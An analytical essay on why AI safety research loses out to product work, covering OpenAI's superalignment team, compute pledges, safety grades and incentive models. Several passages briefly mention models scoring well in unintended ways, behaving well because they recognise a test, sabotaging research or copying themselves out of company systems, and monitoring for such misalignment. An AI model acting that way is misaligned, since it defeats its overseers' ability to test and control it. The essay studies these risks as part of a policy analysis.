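# Why AI safety research loses ground to product competition: structural and moral explanations

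## The question and the two kinds of explanation

AI companies build products and also study how those products could do harm and how to prevent it. Both kinds of work need the same staff, chips and time, and when they compete, the product often gets priority. Observers disagree about why. Some attribute it to incentives and competition that would affect anyone running such a company, and others to the particular executives who made the decisions.

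The best-known complaint came from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2024. He and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike wrote on X that, over the years, safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time until they reached "a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

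OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Chief executive Sam Altman first replied in a short post, which appears in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a longer note, reproduced in full on a forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They wrote that OpenAI had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely and had adopted a Preparedness Framework, its written procedure for judging whether a new model is dangerous. They conceded that the future would be harder than the past. They also wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

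Leike's complaint and the reply from Altman and Brockman were both about "safety", but they concerned different things that a company can give it or withhold from it. Leike had complained mostly about compute and about how much of the company's attention went to preparing for future models. Altman and Brockman said they were willing to delay releases but made no commitment about compute.

### Safety work, engagement and money

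Safety work is research and testing meant to prevent harm from AI models. It includes trying to provoke dangerous behaviour before a model is released and watching for abuse afterwards. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a model on examples and scores rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does. Reading those computations might let a tester distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test, which is hard to do from the model's answers alone.

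Some safety research has commercial value, because a model that does what its user meant is a better product. The conflict with product work is therefore mainly over other safety work, such as research on systems that do not exist yet or tests whose only visible effect is to delay a launch.

Companies track engagement with their products, meaning how often and how long people use them. Common measures are daily active users and return visits. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI played down time spent and clicks, and said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, and that people ChatGPT helps will decide to subscribe. Return visits are still a measure of engagement, though a more respectable one than time spent. OpenAI admitted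 in the same post that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable.

A consumer chatbot earns money directly from a minority of its users and indirectly from the rest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to enterprises, and usage fees from developers. By December 2026, more than 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in twelve, were paying for consumer or business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that the company shows advertisements only on the free plan and on Go, a cheap entry-level plan. Advertising still brought in only about $3 billion a year at that point, out of total revenue of about $50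 billion, on the annualised figures in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A free user who keeps coming back is therefore worth something now as an audience for advertisements, and perhaps more later as a subscriber.

But engagement and revenue are different targets, and OpenAI has lately moved from engagement towards revenue. In a memo of December 2026, Brockman told staff to treat near-term revenue as the company's most important metric. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called weekly users a proxy that needs "a second step to turn into revenue". He also told staff to resist business pressures that get in the way of the company's mission and promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI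 to push subscriptions, ads*. Eleven months earlier, in its principles for advertising, OpenAI had promised not to optimise for time spent and to put user trust above revenue. A company could keep both promises and refuse every intrusive advertisement, and still give its next batch of chips to whichever team brings in the most money.

### What safety work can lose

Compute and staff are the most tangible loss. Leike's complaint about compute had some support from a member of the superalignment team, who told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied the team's requests, which blocked its work. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running forum post on the departures, excerpts the TechCrunch report. The safety team's share of compute and staff matters here because the team can grow every year and still lose ground if the company and its models grow faster.

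A company can employ hundreds of safety researchers and still give them only a week to test a model before release. Testers need a model that is finished or nearly finished, so their work comes at the end of the schedule. If the launch date is fixed, every earlier delay shortens the time left for testing.

Another question is whether anyone whose job is safety has the authority to stop a release. Weeks after the superalignment team ended, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions (Fortune, 2024). Recommending is weaker than deciding, and the chief executive, who answers for the products, also led the body meant to advise caution about them. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also scattered safety teams across their organisations. All these companies argued that safety work does more good when spread through the company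 than when isolated in one team. Their critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a part in decisions.

Finally, a company can lose the people who do safety research. Leike went to Anthropic, a rival developer, and so did John Schulman, another senior OpenAI figure, as Fortune (2024) reported that August. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control, and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they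 accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests first. An outsider cannot tell from the two statements which account is right. Unlike the other losses, a departure may not be a loss to the field, because a researcher who moves to a rival may go on doing safety work there.

### Two explanations

An explanation is structural if incentives, rivalry or selection would lead most people in the decision-makers' position to the same outcome. On this view, if other competent, well-meaning people replaced OpenAI's executives but had the same investors and competitors, the safety researchers would be short of compute again within a few years. The view's great attraction is that it explains repeated outcomes, such as similar reorganisations at three companies under different leaders, although executives also copy one another.

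The structural explanation also fits OpenAI's history. The founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought it could be trusted with powerful AI more than a for-profit lab like Google's. They later reorganised it to raise tens of billions of dollars, as Axios recounted. They had seen the danger in commercial incentives and designed an organisation to avoid them, but they still turned to investors because building models cost so much.

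A moral-failure explanation is one in which the decision-makers had a workable better option and wrongly declined it. The best evidence for this kind of explanation is that so few people make these decisions and that they control so much. Someone at OpenAI decided how much compute the superalignment team would get, and no competitor dictated the amount. Altman and Brockman themselves wrote that delaying releases would be acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that delay was impossible. Leike seems to have thought that people at the company could act differently, since he ended his thread by telling OpenAI's employees that they could "ship" the cultural change it needed.

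Critics of OpenAI's advertising have used both moral and structural explanations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Facebook kept allowing fraudulent and harmful advertising after it knew of the harm. That criticism is about conduct. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in The New York Times about the commercial incentives that advertising creates, as Communicate reported. Her concern would apply even if everyone now running the advertising business were sincere.

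Both explanations assume that something went wrong, which OpenAI's leaders would not fully accept. They had concluded that the best way to make the technology safe was to release it early to many people, who could get used to it and expose its flaws. If they were right, some of what looks like a loss for safety work is a different way of doing it. This argument defends early release better than it answers Leike's complaint, because a company can learn from today's users without depriving research on future models of resources.

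### Three mechanisms behind the structural explanation

"Structure" can mean at least three things, and a street of lunch stalls can illustrate the differences. Customers can see the prices and the queues but not whether anyone scrubbed the chopping boards.

The first case is rewards inside a firm. The owner of a stall pays her cook by the plate. She wants a clean kitchen and says so often, but each minute of scrubbing costs the cook money, so he scrubs less, even if hers is the only stall in town.

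Suppose instead that the cook earns a flat wage and a second stall opens across the road. Each owner expects that if she spends the first hour cleaning, the other will already be serving. So each cuts the hour, perhaps before the other has cut anything. Both would have been content to clean for an hour if they could have trusted each other to do the same. This is rivalry, which arises only when owners anticipate each other's moves.

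Selection does not require foresight. Suppose the street has ten stalls whose owners ignore their competitors and clean as their parents taught them. Five scrub for an hour a day and five for ten minutes, an average of 35 minutes. The careful ones sell fewer lunches, and after some years three of them have closed. The average across the seven survivors is about 24 minutes, so the street has become dirtier although no owner has changed their habits. Economists would contrast this with adaptation, in which the average moves because individual firms change what they do, as both the cook and the rival owners did.

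The remedies differ too. Paying the cook a flat wage addresses only the first problem. A common rule, a limit that binds all competitors at once, would free the rival owners from guessing about each other. Hygiene grades posted on the door might reverse the selection by sending customers to the clean stalls.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn formally modelled the rivalry mechanism for AI in a working paper summarised by UChicago Harris (2026). In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them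 whether or not they took part, and taking part gives them a chance to win. This would explain how some executives can, without hypocrisy, warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. The result depends on the model's assumptions, above all that being first is worth an enormous amount, and does not establish that any actual executive reasoned this way.

### Explaining and excusing

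Suppose a customer falls ill after eating at the first stall. Being paid by the plate explains why the cook didn't wash the board, but it hardly settles whether he did wrong, since he knew an unwashed board could make people ill and the customer had no way of checking. Explaining an action means showing why it happened and what would have to change to prevent it from happening again. Excusing it also requires a reason to lower the blame, for instance that the better course would have demanded a greater sacrifice than anyone could fairly ask.

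The two questions are related because how much a person could have done differently depends partly on slack, the room a firm has to act against competitive pressure and still survive. An owner with a queue round the corner has far more slack than one who is a bad week from closing. Facts about structure are therefore relevant to blame but don't settle it. How much blame remains when most people would have failed in the same way depends on one's theory of responsibility.

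The structural and moral explanations can both be true, even of a single decision. Suppose an AI company's testers ask for four weeks with a new model and get one. Competition may well explain why nobody at the company considered waiting a year. But if the nearest competing model is months away, competition explains the refusal of the other three weeks much less well, and the executives' own judgement has to explain more of it. Most people in the executives' position might also have refused the three weeks, and been wrong to do so. The two explanations conflict only in stronger forms, where the structural one is that the company had no workable alternative and the moral one is that any decent executive would have given the testers more time.

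## How much ground safety work has lost, and how that is measured

Whether safety work has lost ground depends partly on what one compares it with. Suppose a developer has 500 technical staff, 50 of whom work on safety, and three years later has 2,000, with 100 working on safety. The number of safety staff has doubled, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. The company could announce growth in safety work while a researcher who resigns complains of its decline, and both would be telling the truth.

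Whether the share or the absolute number of safety staff matters more depends on the kind of work. If the company released five models a year at the start and releases twenty now, the number of safety staff per model has fallen from ten to five, and each model probably gets less attention. The share is therefore a fair guide to whether testers can keep up. For basic research, the absolute number matters more. An open question in interpretability doesn't get harder because the company has hired more engineers, and a hundred people should get further with it than fifty. Even so, many of the other 1,900 employees are building the systems that the research is supposed to make safe, and they may finish those systems before the research is done.

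According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing, but not as fast as deployment. There are more safety benchmarks, more organisations with responsible AI policies, and more countries with government-backed safety institutes. But "responsible AI" is a broader category than safety work, since it also includes privacy and accountability for a model's harms. It is also hard to say how many new policies would keep pace with a given amount of deployment. Measuring safety's share of AI work requires counting both in the same unit, such as chips, papers or people.

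### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute

The most specific evidence about resources concerns OpenAI's superalignment team. OpenAI launched the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superalignment. The team lasted about ten months.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. It relied on a much smaller allocation from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but management routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team of about 25 still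 did some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The size of the shortfall depends on what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. If it meant 20% in each of the four years, the team's 1–2% was between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was promised. If it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%, the team was getting between a fifth and two fifths. The team was on schedule only if OpenAI intended to deliver most of the compute in the final year, and OpenAI dissolved the team long before then. These fractions assume that the 1–2% refers to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If it refers to a total that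 had since doubled, the team was getting the equivalent of 2–4% of the original amount.

OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Compute that other groups spent on the problem could therefore count towards the 20%. The company could have defended itself with a combined figure for all its teams, but it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

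His sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. They also feared for their jobs or equity, which gave them reason to keep quiet. The account is fairly strong because six of them agreed on the main point, and it matched what Leike wrote publicly.

The reporting is weaker evidence of a decline. Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case it had little access to lose. It is also unclear how often OpenAI refused requests from product teams, which presumably wanted more chips too. The reporting does establish that, over ten months, one company delivered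 far less compute than it had promised.

A research team's allocation also leaves out the computing used for everyday safety work. OpenAI described some of this work in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine developers. It said it uses a frontier-class model, set to maximum reasoning effort, to monitor all standard deployments of its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. This must take considerable computing, and it is safety work, though not the kind that Leike said was short of compute.

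### Papers and people

To estimate the safety share of AI research, one uses keywords or a classifier to identify the safety papers from some period, then divides their number by the total. The result depends heavily on how safety is defined. A paper on getting models to follow instructions might count as alignment or as product improvement. Tech Brew reports that Altman told The New Yorker OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a broad classifier would count both.

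Ahmed and co-authors found that AI firms publish little on responsible AI. A firm that publishes little may be doing little, or it may be keeping its results private. The finding is more damaging for a firm that publishes heavily on other AI topics, because general secrecy can't explain the difference. But the finding covers only publications, and some safety work never becomes a paper. OpenAI opened an Alignment Blog in December 2025 to share research in progress, and Anthropic has a similar site. Outsiders who test an OpenAI model before release need the company's approval to publish what they learned in that period. The American and British government institutes choose to keep some of their findings private. If researchers are moving from journals to blogs and confidential reports, the safety share of papers could fall while the amount of safety research rises.

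Counting staff would avoid this problem, but the large developers don't provide the numbers. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety research teams and estimate the number of full-time technical staff on each. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"), and its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't say how many people were in them. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, two of them on interpretability, and Anthropic listed teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous capabilities.

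OpenAI's list probably has more people on it than the 25 who were on the superalignment team in 2024. But comparing the two would overstate the growth in safety staff, because OpenAI also had safety researchers on other teams that year. Without both numbers for both years, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind resembles the invented company with the doubled staff and the halved share.

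Departures are easier to count because the people who leave often announce it. Kahn reported that at least six safety researchers had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, not including Leike and Sutskever. By August, Fortune (2024) could name eight, again without those two, though the lists may overlap. These counts are a poor measure of how many safety researchers remain, because leaving a company in protest makes news and joining one seldom does. They are more useful for judging how much experience was lost. Sutskever's successor, for example, did not inherit his influence over the compute budget.

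### Time for testing

Press reports in 2024 and 2025 described testing before release as shrinking from months to days. If testers had days for a system that would once have had months, they surely missed things. But durations for different models are hard to compare, because automated tests get faster and an update to a familiar model needs less work than a new model. The months spent on an early model may also include time for fixing the problems testers found.

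For 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks", so they presumably meant between two and three. The companies reported this figure themselves, and it describes only their longest arrangement, so other outside evaluators may have had far less time. It also doesn't cover internal testing.

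Testers need the right kind of access to a model as well as time. Google DeepMind gave outside testers a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro without the filters relevant to their field. OpenAI went further and gave some evaluators a model that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it provided the model's visible reasoning to those who required it. An expert could learn more from a week with such a model than from a month with the public one. OpenAI also shared early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates, which lets testers start earlier.

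Outside evaluators can also run short of capacity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. According to OpenAI, METR lacked the capacity and gave priority to a longer joint project on the risks of models doing AI research and escaping control.

Counting the days before public launch misses the risks of using a model inside the company. In the same survey, OpenAI answered that outside tests had finished only after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company. That is early enough for the risk that the public will misuse a model, but too late for the risk that a model will sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, because the model is already at work there. OpenAI acknowledged the danger and said that it was speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards for internal use.

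### Authority and organisation

The easiest sign of lost authority to spot is the disbanding of a safety team. OpenAI disbanded two in 2024, the superalignment team and the AGI readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who joined the readiness team in 2021, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to NeuronFeed, she said that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but that the company had since become "more like a product-focused organization". Her impression is first-hand, although it supports Musk's side on the central issue in the suit, which is whether OpenAI abandoned its mission for commerce.

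A team's dissolution is a poor measure of how much safety work has been lost. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered whether moving the superalignment researchers into the main research arm might do some good, though he granted that critics had reason to be sceptical. To tell whether it did, one would need to know what those researchers were working on a year later.

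Campbell also testified that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. This incident bears more directly on authority, because a review board can't do much about a product that is released before the review. However, it was only one release, and Microsoft made it rather than OpenAI.

The institute's grades give a wider view. A panel of seven experts judged the nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition in December 2025. That edition covered eight of the nine companies.

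| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Four companies' grades fell between the two editions, one rose and three stayed the same. The editions are not quite comparable, because the Future of Life Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one panel member was new. The grades also partly depend on disclosure and agreement with the institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not this one, which may explain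 some of its fall. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and can't always distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

The comments behind the grades are more useful than the grades for judging how much authority safety staff have. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. It could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Both are serious weaknesses but not necessarily losses, since safety staff may never have had a veto at either company.

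Safety has lost ground in the companies' written commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new documents. An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, it rated "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes well beyond OpenAI's framework, which permits lower standards under that condition but contains no plan to adopt them.

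A company's pledges don't always match its conduct. OpenAI weakened a pledge but still paused some of its training in 2026 when something went wrong, and it did not keep a strong pledge to its superalignment team. Still, safety staff can cite a firm rule when they argue for delay. If the rule has an exception based on what competitors do, people who oppose the delay can cite that exception.

### Safety work outside the developers

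All these measures mainly cover the developers, and a growing amount of safety work happens elsewhere. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Apollo Research had tested GPT-5.5 for deception, SecureBio for help with biological weapons and Irregular for hacking, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI had tried to break the model's safeguards. The American and British government institutes also ran tests. Meta named eight outside organisations and Google DeepMind three. Apollo appears on all three companies' lists, which suggests that testing other companies' models has become a business. If a developer pays such a firm instead of hiring more testers, a count of its staff will make it look as if it had neglected safety.

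Outside work is not always independent. Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says the payment never depends on their conclusions. When the institute asked about ties, OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it.

Some of the money for outside research also comes from the developers. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. That is a substantial sum for academics, but OpenAI takes in about as much every eighty minutes, based on annualised revenue of $50 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the company, has promised at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. That term covers independent testing and industry standards as well as basic safety research, and the foundation also spends on health,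 so it is unclear how much will go to alignment.

Of the four losses, the loss of authority is the best documented, at least on paper, because four leading developers have softened commitments whose original text is still public. The loss of compute is well documented for one team at OpenAI but barely documented for the industry as a whole. The evidence for lost testing time is suggestive but thin. Researchers have certainly left, but the large developers have not published the figures needed to tell whether their safety staff shrank, in number or as a share of all staff. The main question is therefore why companies that are probably doing more safety work than before keep making commitments to it that they later break or weaken.

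## Why companies find product work easier to reward than safety work

A company can value safety as highly as its products and still reward its product staff more, because it can see more clearly what they achieved. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem to explain why firms so often pay a flat wage even when they can measure part of what an employee produces. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no standardised test measured.

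### A bonus for each task

In the model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks. Her employer can't observe that effort. For each task, he sees only a measure equal to her effort plus random noise. He pays her a fixed sum and a bonus for each unit he measures. A larger bonus makes her work harder but also makes her income depend more on luck. She dislikes that, so he has to pay her extra to accept it. The noisier the measure, the more a given bonus costs him.

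Suppose each unit of effort produces output worth 1 to the company, and call the bonus per unit b. Three other quantities matter:

- r is the employee's aversion to risk.
- c is how fast effort becomes costly to her. If each further unit costs her c times the effort she is already making, she stops when that cost reaches the bonus, at an effort of b/c.
- v is the noise in the measure, expressed as a variance (the average squared error).

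At that effort the company gains b/c, the employee bears a cost of b²/2c, and the risk costs a further rvb²/2. If the tasks are independent, so that working on one doesn't make the other more tiring, the bonus that leaves the largest surplus for the two of them together is

b = 1/(1 + rcv)

With no noise, the bonus equals the full value of the output. As the noise grows, the best bonus shrinks towards zero.

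Suppose that rc = 1 and that an employee works on both a chatbot's popularity and its safety. The company can count users every day, so the noise in its measure of product work is only 0.25, and the best bonus is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Its measure of safety work is much noisier, at 9, so the best bonus is 1/10, or 0.1. Since effort is b/c, product work gets eight times the effort, even though I have in effect assumed that the company cares equally about both tasks.

 

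The numbers are invented, and the ratio depends on them, but if the two tasks are otherwise alike, the bonus for safety work is smaller whenever performance on it is measured less precisely than performance on product work.

### When tasks compete for the same hours

In practice, the tasks usually aren't independent, because an hour spent on a product is an hour not spent on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered an employee whose tiredness depends only on her total hours. If she moves an hour from safety to product work, she is no more tired and earns 0.8 instead of 0.1. The same is true of every other hour, so she does no safety work. Bonuses of 0.8 and 0.79 would have the same result. If the company can't measure safety work at all, and so pays no bonus for it, any bonus for product work reduces safety effort to zero.

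Real employees are less extreme than those in the model. Many safety researchers chose the work because they care about it, and they would give up some pay to keep doing it. People in the model can enjoy work up to a point, but they enjoy all tasks equally. The prediction of zero therefore fits an engineer with a few safety duties better than it fits a committed specialist.

The economists proposed dropping the bonus for the measurable task. An employee on flat pay will still work a comfortable number of hours, and she will divide them as instructed because she has no preference between the tasks. They proved that this is the best policy if the job is worthless to the employer without the unmeasured part. On this model, a company that considered safety indispensable should stop rewarding launches so heavily. The model explains why an engineer neglects safety when her bonuses favor launches,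 but not why a company would keep those bonuses. Perhaps its executives haven't noticed the effect, or perhaps they expect to profit without much safety work.

Another remedy is to split the jobs, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another the ones that are hard to measure, with weaker bonuses for the second person. This is an argument for a dedicated safety team rather than safety staff spread across the company. A full-time interpretability researcher has no product work to shift her hours to. But she still needs chips, and the manager who allocates them usually has to consider products too.

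### Goals, chips and promotions

Interpretability is especially hard to reward by results. A project may take two years and have nothing finished to show in most quarters. It has no launch date, so nobody outside the team notices when it slips. Much of the benefit is harm that doesn't happen. Suppose the research halves the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 2% to 1%. A year without an accident was 98% likely without the research and is 99% likely with it, so a quiet year is almost no evidence that the research worked. Even over a century, the company would expect two accidents without the research and one with it, a difference that could easily be obscured by chance.

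The company could instead count papers, or the faults that interpretability researchers find for product teams. Those measures are less noisy, but they would recreate the teachers' problem within safety work by giving researchers a reason to choose problems that produce papers or quick fixes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions, which few AI researchers earn. AI companies more often reward researchers through goals, resources and promotions, so applying the model to them is partly an analogy. I think the analogy is good because the people who hand out these rewards also have to judge work from imperfect measures.

 

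Teams want quarterly goals that they can show they have met by the end of the quarter, such as raising weekly return visits by 2%. An interpretability team can't show that quickly whether the model hides its intentions, so it will probably promise something smaller, such as trying an existing method on three more models.

When teams request compute, the product team can often point to an A/B test and forecast how much revenue more chips would bring in, while the interpretability team has a hypothesis. A manager who may have to justify her decision later will find the forecast easier to defend, even if she thinks the hypothesis matters as much. Frequent reviews make this worse for long projects. A two-year project with an 80% chance of keeping its chips at each quarterly review has only about a one-in-six chance of keeping them through all eight. OpenAI's superalignment team faced such quarterly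 reviews.

At promotion time, an engineer can cite a launch and the number of people who use the product. A tester who found a dangerous flaw and delayed the launch can cite the delay, but she can only guess whether she prevented an accident. The engineer is then more likely to become the manager who sets the next goals and decides compute requests.

### What staff say about their incentives

Interviews with people who work on responsible AI fit this account fairly well. The older studies describe an earlier period, since researchers did the fieldwork before ChatGPT's release or around that time. Many of the interviewees also worked on fairness rather than alignment.

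For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs. Most interviewees said they had no metrics that captured the work's effect, and those in product teams often had to translate that effect into clicks, new users or lost customers. Some complained that performance reviews ignored the work. Others thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. The most common pattern was for organisations to act only under outside pressure, such as disastrous press coverage.

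*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four with machine-learning staff outside ethics work. The ethics staff generally found product teams friendly until ethics advice threatened a launch date. One said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". Ethics staff also lacked the authority to require changes before a launch, so they relied on personal relationships. Frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

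The same intern worked at a company whose business depended on engagement, where he assessed whether it should slow down some of its AI products. The burden of proof fell almost entirely on the people asking for caution. To persuade the company, his team had to show that it would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company kept favouring features that raised engagement.

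But incentives don't explain everything in these interviews. Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and bristled at the suggestion. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racially biased algorithms. A bonus scheme might explain why he didn't look for problems, but it is a weaker explanation for his confidence that there were few.

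Both samples are small and far from random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Ethics staff may also have been more willing than their colleagues to blame the company for their own failures.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers, who set a product team's priorities, and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. Ethics staff had described product managers as the people with the power, but the managers saw themselves as upholding standards that their superiors set. One said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like. This lack of clarity partly supports the model,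 since a company can hardly measure what it hasn't defined, but it also suggests that better bonuses alone would achieve little.

In the survey, about 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25% had audited AI tools, and 14% had done red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Audits and red teaming were more common where respondents reported clear incentives, but Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant link between incentives and privacy precautions or transparency measures. An employee can take privacy precautions alone and with little effort, whereas an audit takes up other people's time.

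The survey found that the odds of red teaming were 14 times as high where a company had a policy on generative AI, but this does not mean red teaming was 14 times as likely. If 5% of staff did red teaming without a policy, about 42% would do it with one, which is about 8.5 times the share. The survey also does not show that policies caused the difference, because careful companies may be more likely both to write policies and to test their products. Many respondents worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail, rather than at the companies that build the most capable models.

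There has been progress since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found more formal policies, more specialised jobs and, at leading firms, risk thresholds that AI tools must meet before deployment, but support from employers was still uneven. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments, so this literature describes what staff experience much better than it shows what causes it. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), another study of practitioners, attributes ethical lapses more to structural and psychological pressures than to individual indifference. That may be right, but practitioners have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation for lapses in their own profession.

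### Release gates and ring-fenced budgets

A company can protect safety work without tying rewards to its results. It can refuse to release a model until the model passes certain tests, an arrangement known as a release gate. It can also set aside a budget for safety research that no other team can use. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that rules can substitute for bonuses and are most useful where performance is hard to measure. Their model is therefore a weak excuse for executives who fail to protect safety work because they can't measure it well.

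When a gate blocks launch until a safety test is done, the bonus for shipping gives engineers a reason to get the test done. However, they have a reason to pass the test, which isn't quite the same as making the model safe. Ali and colleagues found that when ethics staff offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. A gate works best when the company sets a meaningful pass mark before anyone knows the model's score. It is much less useful for questions such as whether a model is honest, for which researchers have no agreed test.

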